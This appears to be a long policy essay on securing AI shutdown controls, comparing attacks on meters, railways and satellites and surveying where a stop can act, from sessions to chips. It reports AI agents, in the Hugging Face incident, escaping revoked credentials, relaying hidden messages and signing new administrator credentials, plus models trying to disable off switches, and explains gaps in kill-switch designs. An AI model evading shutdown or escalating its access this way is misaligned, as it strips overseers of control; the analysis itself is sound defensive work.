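No publicly known attack has blacked out a country through its meters. This may be because the protections work, or only because nobody capable has wanted to try. Authorised users have also caused trouble, which requiring two valid signatures does not prevent. In early 2023 the British regulator Ofgem had suppliers pause forced moves to prepayment, including remote ones, because of concern about how suppliers were treating vulnerable customers.

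Some of these protections would not suit AI well. No energy supplier urgently needs to disconnect a million homes, so it loses little by waiting fourteen days or accepting a daily limit. An AI provider may need to cut off every customer within minutes, and a limit would slow a justified shutdown as much as a malicious one. The measures for restoring service, such as backup keys and a second party who can take control, are easier to apply to AI.

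### What an attacker gains

An attacker who wants to do harm has a reason to switch a system off: the damage a shutdown causes, which is also what makes an honest operator hesitate to do it.

The 1,000 hospitals that each lose $100,000 a day without their model would together lose $100 million a day. If every hospital ran its own copy behind its own controls, an attacker would need 1,000 break-ins to stop them all. At $200,000 each, those would cost $200 million, twice the damage done in a day. If one provider ran the model for all the hospitals, a single break-in would do the same damage. Even if the provider made its switch a hundred times as hard to capture, raising the attacker's cost to $20 million, a hostile state might still be willing to pay that to do $100 million of damage a day.

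The invented figures exaggerate the contrast. An attacker who has broken into ten hospitals will find the eleventh easier, especially if they all bought the same software, and a large provider can afford better security staff than a small hospital. Relying on one provider is therefore not always less secure. But the provider has to keep improving its defences as customers join, and it may not want to pay for this, since the hospitals bear most of the loss from an attack. Writing about smart meters, Anderson and Fuloria make the general point that "systems are much harder to protect when incentives conflict".

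Longer outages also do more damage, so an attacker who triggers a shutdown has a reason to sabotage the restart too, for example by changing the meters' keys. A provider that can restore service in an hour is a much less attractive target than one that needs a week, even if both are equally easy to break into.

An attacker who blocks a needed shutdown has a different aim, which is to let the harm it would have prevented happen. Blocking the shutdown achieves nothing without an emergency, so the attacker must wait for one or cause one, and keep the sabotage hidden until then.

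An attacker can also trick the switch's rightful holder into using it, for instance with faked evidence that a model is dangerous. Heavy reliance on the model gives some protection against this, because a careful operator will demand stronger evidence when a shutdown would do more harm, and stronger evidence is harder to fake. It gives no such protection against an attacker who has stolen a working login.

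### Four attacks from other industries

On the night of 25 August 2023, someone broadcast the Polish railways' emergency-stop signal near Szczecin and halted about 20 trains. The Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin went out on the same radio channel. Trains were running again within hours, and no one was injured. More false signals followed elsewhere in the country, and police arrested two Polish citizens in the eastern city of Białystok.

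The emergency stop signal on Poland's railways travelled by analogue radio and carried no proof of who had sent it. This was reasonable when the main concern was collisions, because anyone who saw danger on the line could immediately stop every train nearby. It also meant that a prankster could do the same. Poland could tolerate false stops because a stationary train is usually safe and easy to restart. A false shutdown of an AI service that hospitals depend on would be more harmful, so its provider would have to check who is giving the order.

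The attack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network, did more lasting damage. On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, an intruder entered the part of the network that staff used to manage customers' modems. According to Viasat, the American company that owned KA-SAT, the intruder then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data they needed to connect. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating power. Viasat shipped about 30,000 replacement modems. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

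The ability to change those modems' settings remotely was enough to shut them down, even though nobody had designed an off switch for them. An AI provider that wants to know who could shut down its service should therefore also count the people and programs that can push an update, change customers' permissions or delete stored models. A routine command seldom needs to reach every device in the same minute, so the system can reasonably hold any command that would do so until a second person has reviewed it.

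In 2017 attackers broke into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut the process down in dangerous conditions, such as when the pressure rises too far. The attackers' malware, which researchers named TRITON, could reprogram the controllers. In August a fault in the attack made some of them shut down part of the plant, and an investigation uncovered the malware. Engineers had examined a similar shutdown in June without finding it. The United States later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

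The attackers' final aim is uncertain, but the most likely reason to disable such controllers is to keep them from stopping a later accident or attack. Had the malware worked properly, the plant would have looked normal until it needed to shut down. The controllers had a physical key that was supposed to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming and did not routinely check it. The plant was saved because its controllers stopped the process when something went wrong inside them, which caused two false stops.

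WannaCry, malicious software that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, had an off switch that nobody had meant to provide. From 12 May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, saw that each new copy tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address and found that copies did no further harm if they got an answer. Other people then used networks of hijacked devices to flood the address with traffic. If they had knocked it offline, new copies of WannaCry would again have encrypted files.

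WannaCry's kill-switch address survived, but the design was poor for defenders. The malware ran unless it received a signal to stop, so anyone who blocked the signal could keep it running. Some network administrators nearly did so by accident when they blocked the address because it looked suspicious. OpenAI's Control Room fails closed, so an attacker who flooded it with traffic would cause a false stop instead.

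### Who would attack an AI shutdown path

The same people may want a model stopped in one month and kept running in another.

| Possible attacker | Reason to cause a false stop | Reason to block a needed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Disrupt hospitals, banks or cyber defence during a conflict | Keep a hijacked model doing damage |
| Extortionist | Demand payment for restoring the service | Keep a profitable fraud going |
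| Competitor | Win over the stranded customers | Little, unless a rival's accident would help it |
| Insider | Revenge, money or protest | Hide a mistake or protect a favourite project |
| Government exceeding its powers | Punish a company or silence a service | Keep its own system running against a court's order |
| AI system | Disable a system that monitors or competes with it | Finish a task or avoid replacement |

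Hostile states are the most obvious worry, because they have skilled hackers and can benefit from damage without being paid for it. The KA-SAT attack suggests they would wait for the hour when a shutdown would do the most harm. They might also want to take a model away from network defenders, perhaps a day before a planned wave of break-ins. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 accidentally had this effect. The government meant to keep the models from cyberattackers, but defenders lost them too.

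Extortion is probably harder against a hosted model than against electricity meters. Anderson and Fuloria imagined a criminal who switches off a few meters as a demonstration and then demands a ransom to spare the rest. A provider that regains control of its own servers can restore service to its customers without paying, unless the criminal has destroyed the stored model and its backups. The threat is more serious if customers can't wait even a few hours.

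Competitors have more to lose from a criminal investigation than they could gain from briefly shutting down a rival. Reporting the rival to a regulator is less risky. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that Amazon, whose report apparently led to the June order, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Amazon had little reason to want a shutdown for its own sake. But if an official can halt a model based on a report, someone with worse motives can send an exaggerated one in which most of the claims may be true.

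Insiders are difficult to guard against because they don't need to break in. Anderson and Fuloria asked what use a backup key would be if the activist who attacked an energy company had taken a job there. They also list a disgruntled former employee as a possible attacker. An AI company has staff with strong and conflicting views about whether its models should exist, so it can't assume that only money would tempt them to misuse the switch. Some may believe a shutdown is necessary when their employer has refused to order one.

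The government is on the list because it can use a lawful power for an improper purpose. Rozenshtein sets out two readings of the June order. The government's account is that the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix a serious weakness or withdraw the model. The other reading is that officials were punishing a company they disliked. He notes that the government reportedly did not plan to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. This does not prove a bad motive, and Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible. But it shows that even when a switch passes every technical check, outsiders may be unable to tell whether its holder abused it.

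An AI system might attack its own off switch, a threat with no counterpart in the electricity industry. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* reports that developers have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Most such cases come from tests that researchers built to provoke this behaviour, so they are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it. The July break-in at Hugging Face is more troubling in one respect, because nobody had asked the agents to attack that company. An agent that can get into another company's servers while pursuing a test score could presumably also reach a poorly guarded shutdown control.

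An AI system might also use the switch to shut down other AI systems. Barnett and Scher (2025) raise this possibility in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development and use across the world. Among about 400 research questions, they list two on its security. One is how to keep unauthorized people from using it or seizing power through it. The other is how to harden it against human hackers and against, for example, "a misaligned AI shutting off other AI activities".

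The agenda poses these questions without answering them. They matter a great deal to its proposal, because an attacker who seized a switch over all advanced AI could impose the combined stop cost of every service that uses it. Barnett and Scher think that a treaty with the same rules for every country would make a takeover by one government unlikely. That seems right, but the treaty would do little against a thief or an AI system that attacked the machinery directly. If each country shut down its own data centres instead, the shutdown would be slower, but an attacker would gain less by seizing one country's switch.

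### Whether a mandatory kill switch adds to the danger

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to take those steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set fines of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for violating an emergency order.

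*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) presents the central objection to a mandated off switch. The article, written by people who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. It argues that a mandated switch would not solve this problem and would bring new risks to critical infrastructure. It favors rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead.

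*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, calls the switch a backdoor, "a deliberately engineered vulnerability" that attackers will look for and defenders will have to protect indefinitely. As agents spread into banking, power and water, the Act would in effect build this weakness into all of those sectors. The article compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year.

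The comparison with Clipper has two weaknesses. The article acknowledges that Clipper endangered the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch endangers the availability of a service. The 1994 flaw was also different from what the article implies. Matt Blaze, the researcher who found it, showed how users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This was closer to a shutdown failing than to a stranger gaining control of the switch.

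The critics have a better precedent in Greece, where intruders in Vodafone's network in 2004 and 2005 activated wiretapping functions meant for lawful police use and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The case shows that attackers can take over a powerful function built for someone else. Those intruders had months to benefit because nobody noticed them. If an attacker switched off a widely used AI model, people would notice within minutes, though the damage might already be done.

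Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that an off switch could cause disruption and economic harm if officials triggered it "too aggressively or without clear standards". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the law was more likely to be misused than to stop an emergency. He also expected companies to do only the legal minimum, which would create a "false baseline of safety".

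Something like this has happened in the electricity industry. Anderson and Fuloria describe US rules that required power companies to protect their "critical" assets from cyberattack or face heavy fines. A power station that could restart without electricity from the grid counted as critical, because the country would need such stations after a large blackout. Some owners of coal-fired stations removed the diesel generators that made this possible, so their stations no longer fell under the rules and the grid became more fragile. CyberScoop complains that the AI bill uses revenue and computing power to decide which companies are covered, so developers might also be able to restructure to avoid coverage.

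The bill's benefits may also be smaller than its supporters hope. According to CyberScoop, the draft exempts incidents during structured testing, so it would not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. SC Media's commentary *A ‘kill switch’ law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* calls the requirement reasonable but late, because the model has already acted by the time anyone uses the switch.

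The main weakness in the backdoor argument is that, for hosted models, the switch already exists. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June, six weeks before the bill appeared. Rozenshtein describes the result as "a global kill switch", though no law had required Anthropic to build one. Providers also need to be able to block customers, install updates and replace faulty versions, and the KA-SAT attack shows how much damage an intruder can do with such powers. If Congress rejects the bill, providers will still have all of these powers, with whatever protection each company has chosen.

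Smart meters were different because nobody could disconnect millions of homes with a message before they arrived, so Anderson and Fuloria were warning against a new capability. Their argument applies most directly to proposals that would put a remote switch where none exists, such as in chips or in copies of a model that customers run on their own machines. Critics of kill switches are probably right about the danger of those proposals, whatever they conclude about the benefit. The claim that a mandate creates the vulnerability is mostly wrong for a hosted model.

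A mandate could still make an existing vulnerability worse. It would add a government office whose orders the company must obey quickly, and an attacker might impersonate that office or break into it. The threat of a $20 million daily fine gives staff a reason to act first and check afterwards. Employees would be easier to fool if vague rules left them unsure what a valid order looks like. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger the proposed switches, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The sponsors could reduce the risk by specifying how a company must verify an order before acting on it.

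A better measure of such a law is whether it leads companies to guard and test the powers they already have. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, whom ITPro also interviewed, thinks a mandate would at least set an emergency baseline for developers, though it would not make AI secure by itself. The text the sponsors describe requires a company to have the capability to shut down its AI, and a company could meet that requirement with a control that any of fifty engineers can use and nobody has tried since it was installed.

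According to an SC Media commentary, many AI agents run on permanent passwords or broad permissions that nobody has reviewed since the agent was set up. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, checking every request, and automatically withdrawing an agent's access when it breaks the rules. These measures are meant to stop agents from doing harm, but they would also be a first step in protecting the shutdown controls, because they would make it harder for an agent, or someone who had stolen its password, to reach them.

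Anderson and Fuloria also wanted regulators to demand a safety case from energy companies, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to use, with an analysis of every way someone might cut off the supply and how the company would recover. They wanted outsiders to review the design and the test plan in public. Both requirements would suit AI providers. A provider worried that publication would help attackers could keep its keys and the names of their holders secret and still let independent experts examine who can stop the model, who can prevent a stop, and how long it takes to undo either.

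## Where a stop can act, from user accounts to chips

Suppose the bank in the running example finds on a Saturday afternoon that one of its agents is paying money into the wrong accounts. The agent uses a hosted model that hospitals and software firms also rely on. Somebody could stop the agent at any of six layers.

| Layer | What the command does | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| User account or session | Ends one run of the agent, or everything one customer does | Colleagues who share the account |
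| Agent's credentials | Makes other systems reject the agent | Any program that shares the credentials |
| Serving software | Refuses all requests to the model | Every customer of that model |
| Network links | Disconnects the machines involved | Everything else that uses those links |
| Data-centre power | Cuts the electricity to a room or building | Every other service in it |
| Chip | Makes the chip refuse to work | Whatever else the chip was running |

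The bank itself can close the session and cancel the credentials. It needs the provider's help to stop the model, and it may not know which building the model runs in.

On 20 August 2026, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that run AI agents. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its rule that these organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'". The NCSC warns that ending the AI process may not be enough, so operators should also be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and break its connection to the model. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

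### Accounts and sessions

Closing a session ends one conversation or one run of an agent, while suspending an account ends all of its owner's use of the model. Either command normally takes effect the next time the agent calls the model, which is within seconds for a busy agent. Few other people are affected unless many share the account, as when a bank's 3,000 employees use one company account. Payments and tasks that the agent has already passed to other systems still go ahead.

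Suspending accounts works badly against people who expect it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The company investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. Each ban may have taken seconds, but the hackers could keep working through any account that Anthropic had not yet found.

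To misuse this layer, an attacker needs a support employee's access or a convincing false complaint about a customer. The attacker would have to repeat the work for each customer, so this is a poor way to disrupt a whole country.

### Credentials

An agent needs credentials to do anything outside its own program. These are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity. Without credentials, the agent may keep writing payment instructions, but the payment system rejects them.

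Okta, which manages logins for other companies, offers a kill switch of this kind. According to Okta's support page, an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that issues its tokens, which are temporary passes. The agent then gets no new tokens, but the ones it holds stay valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. Suppose a token lasts an hour and the agent makes a payment every ten seconds. If the administrator forgets to revoke a token that is halfway through its hour, the agent can make another 180 payments.

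The NCSC therefore recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, because if twenty agents share a login, revoking it to stop one stops them all.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects business systems, puts its kill switch between the agent and the model. The agent's requests pass through a gateway called a model proxy. One policy flags suspicious behaviour for a person to review. If that person quarantines the agent, a second policy rejects any request that carries the agent's identity. According to MuleSoft's launch announcement, shutting down the whole environment in which a company's agents run would instead take several minutes and stop healthy agents too. MuleSoft claims that its kill switch lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or an entire customer organisation, and reverse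 a mistaken stop in seconds.

The announcement also claims that a quarantine blocks the agent at every proxy at once. According to the product's documentation, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the block works only at proxies where an administrator has applied the kill-switch policy, and only on gateways that customers manage themselves. If a bank had applied the policy to nine of its ten proxies, the agent could still get through the tenth. The policy also blocks only exact matches with the blocked identity, so an agent that had obtained another agent's token would probably pass.

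Some commercial switches need no human decision. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes one that detects when agents repeatedly start work on the same records, and can disable their trigger once the repetition passes a threshold. It is meant to save customers from paying for useless work, a much smaller problem than an agent trying to get around its restrictions.

Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it, as OpenAI's experience before and after the Hugging Face break-in shows. OpenAI's technical report says that on 5 July 2026 staff found that agents had taken over an internal server that supplied software packages. Staff took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to pass messages to one another through the same service. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found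 material that earlier agents had left behind, including what they needed to sign new administrator credentials for themselves. An agent that can sign new credentials can replace the revoked ones, so responders also have to replace the signing key.

The administrator of a company's identity system can stop all the company's agents, and so can an attacker who steals the administrator's login. That login is therefore worth far more to an attacker than any one agent's password.

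### The software that runs the model

The provider's serving software receives requests, runs the model and returns its answers. OpenAI's Control Room acts at this layer on one research job at a time. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also took effect here, for every customer. The software can start refusing requests within seconds of the instruction, although Anthropic's withdrawal took hours.

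Withdrawing a model stops every agent that depends on it, however many accounts and credentials those agents hold. But if a model were withdrawn because of a fault in a bank's payments, hospitals that use the same model would also lose their summaries.

An agent can keep running even after this if its programmers have set it to switch to another model when the first one stops responding. That is a sensible fallback for a hospital, but in an emergency it means that the agent carries on under a different model with the same instructions and the same access to the payment system. Whoever orders the shutdown needs to know whether the danger comes from the model or from what the agent has been told to do.

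A provider may also lose track of some copies of a model. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models behind the Hugging Face break-in, but on 29 July they shut down one more saved version, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI was searching its own servers, with outside experts helping and the whole company on alert. An inspector without a list of the copies would probably take longer to find them.

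Those who could misuse this layer are the provider's engineers, anyone who steals their access, and a government that can give the provider orders.

### Network links and Nvidia's Sentry

Disconnecting a machine from the network can take less than a second. The agent's program keeps running and may still damage files on that machine, but it can no longer reach the payment system. If the model runs elsewhere on the network, the agent also stops receiving decisions from it.

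The NCSC prefers that operators restrict the network before anything goes wrong, by allowing only connections on an approved list. Turner describes a four-level scale that runs from unrestricted access to no external network, where the model runs locally. At that strictest level, cutting the external network would not stop the agent, because the agent and its model are both on the local side, so staff would have to stop the model on the premises.

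Cutting a network can also lock out the people trying to fix the problem. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. Engineers could not reach the equipment remotely and had to go to it in person, and the company's services were down for about six hours. To see what a disconnected machine is doing, operators need an out-of-band channel, a control connection separate from the network and software of the system it controls.

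Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a product for this layer in 2026. Its software part, OpenShell, confines an agent to approved files and connections. Its other part, Sentry, monitors the agent from a separate processor that handles the server's network traffic and sits on the only path between the agent and the model (Nvidia, 2026). Even an agent that had taken complete control of its own machine would have to send its requests through that processor. Sentry compares each request with the owner's rules and reads the machine's memory for signs that someone has tampered with the agent's program. Nvidia claims that it can contain an agent within milliseconds.

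That figure comes from the vendor, and it cannot include the time taken to discover a harm that no rule covers. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that the companies deploying agents must write the rules, and that the platform will not automatically stop an agent from deceiving people or making mistakes. The bank's agent has permission to make payments, so it may break no rule if it sends one to the wrong customer. Sentry is better suited to an agent that tries to reach a server it has no reason to contact, as OpenAI's agents did.

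An attacker who gained control of the rules could also use this speed to cut off all the agents behind these processors before anyone had time to object. Customers could reduce that risk by trying each new rule on a few machines first, but urgent rules would then take longer to reach the rest.

### The emergency power-off button

Many data centres have a button that cuts the electricity to a whole room. Schneider Electric's *Understanding EPO and its Downtime Risks* (2015) describes an emergency power-off system, or EPO, as a way to power down one piece of equipment or an entire installation from a single point. According to TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?*, it is meant to protect people in fires, floods and electrocutions and to make the building safer for rescuers. It therefore has to disconnect the backup batteries as well as the mains, which defeats the owner's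 precautions against losing power.

UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a typical arrangement, in which a server room has a covered button at each exit and any one of them shuts down everything in the room. Someone escaping a fire can press the button on the way out, but someone trying to leave a locked room may mistake it for a door release. TechTarget says accidental presses have historically been a major cause of data-centre outages, and that this mistake is usually the reason for them.

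Data Center Knowledge's *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* reports on a conference talk titled "EPO: A Data Center Heart Attack Waiting to Happen". The speaker called the emergency power-off (EPO) system "a single point of failure". He cited a maker of backup power supplies that had counted 20 EPO incidents between January 2002 and June 2003. These were 13% of all failures of such supplies in that period, so the total was only about 150. These old figures from one company can't show how often a data centre with an EPO button goes years without an accident, but they do suggest that a simple switch within reach of ordinary staff will sometimes cause a power outage.

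Owners have since put the buttons under lift-up covers, sometimes with an alarm. The American electrical code has allowed them to move the button out of the computer room since 2011, as IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017) notes, though older installations remain. Moving it makes accidents less likely, but someone escaping a fire may have further to go to reach it. An intruder has to get into the building to misuse the button, so one person can't easily repeat the attack at many sites, though the harm at a single site can be great.

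Cutting the power is a less reliable way to stop an AI model than it looks. Large providers run popular models in several data centres, and their software sends requests elsewhere when one site fails. Pressing the button might cut off every other service in the building and leave the bank's agent running after a short pause. To stop the model this way, someone would have to cut the power at every site that runs it, and the stored copies would still be there when the power returned. Restoring the building's other services might take much longer than the emergency did, because computers can't shut down properly when they lose power abruptly. Cutting the public supply to the building would be even less effective, since data centres have generators and often enough fuel for a day or more.

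### Chips that need a licence

A control built into the chip would apply regardless of who owned the building or which model was running. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed an "operating licence" for advanced AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A chip would work only while its licence was valid, and the licence would expire unless someone renewed it. The licence could be a digitally signed message with an end date. A security module on the chip would check the signature and the date, and would stop or slow the chip once the date had passed. A regulator could then disable smuggled chips by refusing to renew their licences.

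This is a heartbeat design, in which the system runs only while it regularly receives a valid permission signal. If someone blocks a chip's renewals, the chip eventually stops, whereas WannaCry kept running if someone blocked its signal.

If chips' licences last 30 days and come up for renewal on different dates, a chip will run for another 15 days on average after the regulator stops renewing them. That delay might be acceptable when the problem is smuggled chips, but it is too long when an agent is misdirecting payments now. Hourly licences would cut the average to half an hour, but every chip would then depend on a renewal service that could never be down for long.

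A basic licence also covers everything a chip runs, so a stop aimed at the bank's agent would also stop the hospitals' summaries if they were running on the same chip. Chips sold before the scheme began, or made by companies outside it, would keep working. An owner who moved the model to such chips would escape the control entirely.

The technology is not yet ready for use. The CNAS report argued that leading companies' chips already contained many of the necessary parts, although these would need better protection against an owner determined to tamper with them. A year later, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, the paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave controls built into chips its lowest rating for readiness, reserved for measures that lack "even functional prototypes". Both assessments can be right, because a chip can have a secure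 place to store a key long before anyone has built a licensing system that can withstand years of tampering by a hostile owner. MIRI's paper rates restrictions that a data centre applies to its own equipment as ready, but those depend on the operator's cooperation or inspectors on site.

In August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its chips, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a permanent switch in the hardware would help hackers and hostile governments and undermine trust in American technology. He did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers, but that does not make the security argument wrong.

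Supporters of chip controls reply that many of them are asking only for a way to verify where a chip is, which does not require the power to turn it off. They also argue that controls on a chip need not involve secret monitoring or an insecure back door, a point the CNAS report made before Nvidia objected.

The strength of the second reply depends on the design. If chips could be switched off by a remote command, a thief who stole the key for signing commands could stop every chip that accepted it, perhaps within minutes. Reber's warning fits that design well. If chips instead needed licences to run, a thief who stole the key for signing licences could keep forbidden chips running, but could not use it to stop anyone else's, because their existing licences would still be valid. To cause a false stop, the thief would have to keep the renewal service offline until licences ran out. If every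 chip renewed its 30-day licence halfway through, the service would have at least 15 days to recover before the first chip stopped.

Long licences therefore answer much of Nvidia's objection about hackers, because they are too slow to use in an emergency. They don't reassure a foreign buyer who fears that the American government will refuse a renewal for its own reasons, because the government keeps that power however well the keys are guarded.

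American lawmakers have mostly pursued the narrower goal of tracking chips. Members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would require advanced chips for export to have a means of verifying their location, make exporters report diverted chips, and have the government study further security mechanisms. It would not itself require an off switch or an operating licence. Representative Bill Foster, one of the House sponsors, had earlier called for rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that can help a data centre's owner verify where its chips are, and repeated that its chips contained no kill switch.

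The customer decides whether to install Sentry and what rules it enforces, and Sentry cuts off an agent without disabling the AI chip. Those are close to the conditions that made remote wiping acceptable to Reber, so Sentry is less of a reversal of Nvidia's position than Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* may suggest by using the disputed term in its headline. Because the customer controls Sentry, it doesn't help against a customer who wants the agent to misbehave.

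### Agents and copies on other people's machines

The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own servers, so OpenAI could have ended the agents' part in the attack at any time if it had known about it. But the agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked every few seconds for new commands. They were also storing files in somebody's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and working through software that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the internet. Stopping the model would have cut off new commands from the agents, but it would not have removed the program from Hugging Face's servers or made the stolen credentials useless.

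Hugging Face had to do that part, and did so before either company knew whose agents they were. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible.

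The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy to trace, for example by using internet addresses that outsiders can look up. With traceable traffic, Hugging Face might have known whom to call. But tracing works only while the traffic leaves by its normal route, and OpenAI's agents were sending some of theirs through other companies' services.

A broader shutdown could have made matters worse. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). If somebody had halted every capable model in response to an unidentified AI attack, the company might have lost its best means of investigating while the program on its servers kept running.

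No central control can stop every copy of an open-weight model, but a stop can still act at some layers. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who is using a copy to commit fraud, a bank can reject the copy's credentials, and a network operator can disconnect the machine it runs on. Each of these measures stops one copy or blocks one route. If 10,000 people are running copies and the authorities persuade or compel 99% of them to stop, 100 people are still running copies, and any of them can make more.

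MIRI's paper lists some ways of finding and containing such copies in an emergency. Investigators could trace an AI system through its internet address. Cloud companies, financial services and websites that offer online work could check customers' identities, which would make it harder for a runaway system to rent computers or earn money. There is more hope of containing a system that has spread to only a few data centres. If it is running on home computers or a network of hijacked machines, tracking it down might be "effectively impossible", according to the paper. It suggests preventing the release or theft of dangerous models. One idea is a model that runs only on particular hardware, which would allow something like the chip-level control that is otherwise missing for a stolen copy, but the paper gives this its lowest readiness rating too.

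### Harder to evade, costlier to use

An agent that loses its session or model may be able to switch to another, but it cannot do anything on a chip that has stopped. Stops at the lower layers are therefore usually harder to evade, though they also affect more people who have nothing to do with the problem. If the bank's agent threatens to misdirect $5 million, closing its session is worthwhile even if the delay to other payments costs $50,000. Withdrawing the model from the 1,000 hospitals that each lose $100,000 a day without it would cost $100 million on the first day, twenty times the threatened loss.

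An attacker would gain little by breaking into the control that stops the bank's session. A command that could stop every chip of a common type would justify years of effort by a hostile state, so it would need much better protection than a session control, even though its owner might expect never to use it.

The danger of losing a layer to an attacker also depends on how many systems one control can stop. An identity administrator's login is near the top of the list and may stop every agent in a multinational company. The power button for a single building is far down the list, but a provider can route work around that building. A long-lived operating licence is lower still and gives a thief little chance to cause a sudden shutdown.

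Operators can also make a drastic stop less disruptive by paying for more isolation. The NCSC's scale for isolating agents runs from sharing a machine with other work to having dedicated hardware. If the bank runs its payments agent and a private copy of the model on machines that do nothing else, it can cut their power without affecting the hospitals. But it loses the savings from sharing, and it still needs another way to make payments on Monday morning.

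## Balancing false stops against failed stops

If a provider worries that its only duty operator will sleep through an alarm, it might give a second operator, in another city, a login that can also halt the model. A stop would then fail only if both operators were out of reach at once. But a thief who wants to cause a false stop could steal either login, and either operator could halt the model by mistake. If the provider instead requires both operators to agree, a thief can't halt the model with one stolen login, but one sleeping operator is enough to prevent a stop.

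Process engineers face the same choice with valves. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline with two safety valves, one after the other, that normally stay open. Closing either valve stops the flow, so one working valve is enough in an emergency, but both must stay open to avoid an unwanted stop. In general, if it takes M of N devices to stop a process, the process keeps running only if at least N − M + 1 of them don't activate.

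False stops can also lead to failed stops. Ye warns that when a safety system trips too often, staff may stop trusting it and bypass it, sometimes permanently.

### The arithmetic of a second switch

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* derives the standard approximations for a safety system's "probability of failure on demand", the chance that it won't work when someone needs it. Let λ be the rate at which a switch develops hidden faults that would keep it from working, and τ the time between the tests that reveal them. If a switch passed its last test *t* years ago, the probability that it has since broken is about λ*t*. This rises from zero just after a test to λτ just before the next one, so it averages λτ/2. With λ = 0.02 a year, or one fault in 50 years, and a test every year, the switch would fail 1% of the times someone needed it.

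If either of two independent switches can stop the system, a stop fails only if both are broken, which has probability (λ*t*)². The average over the year is (λτ)²/3, or 0.013%. This is slightly worse than 1% of 1% because both switches are least reliable in the same weeks, just before the annual test.

A third design has three switches and stops the system when any two of them signal a stop. It fails to stop the system if two are broken. Three different pairs could break, each with a probability of (λτ)²/3, so the total probability is (λτ)², or 0.04%.

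PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for the refining industry, adds false stops to the same example. Each switch also activates for no reason at a rate *s*, here 0.01 times a year.

| Switches needed to stop the system | Chance of a failed stop | False stops a year |
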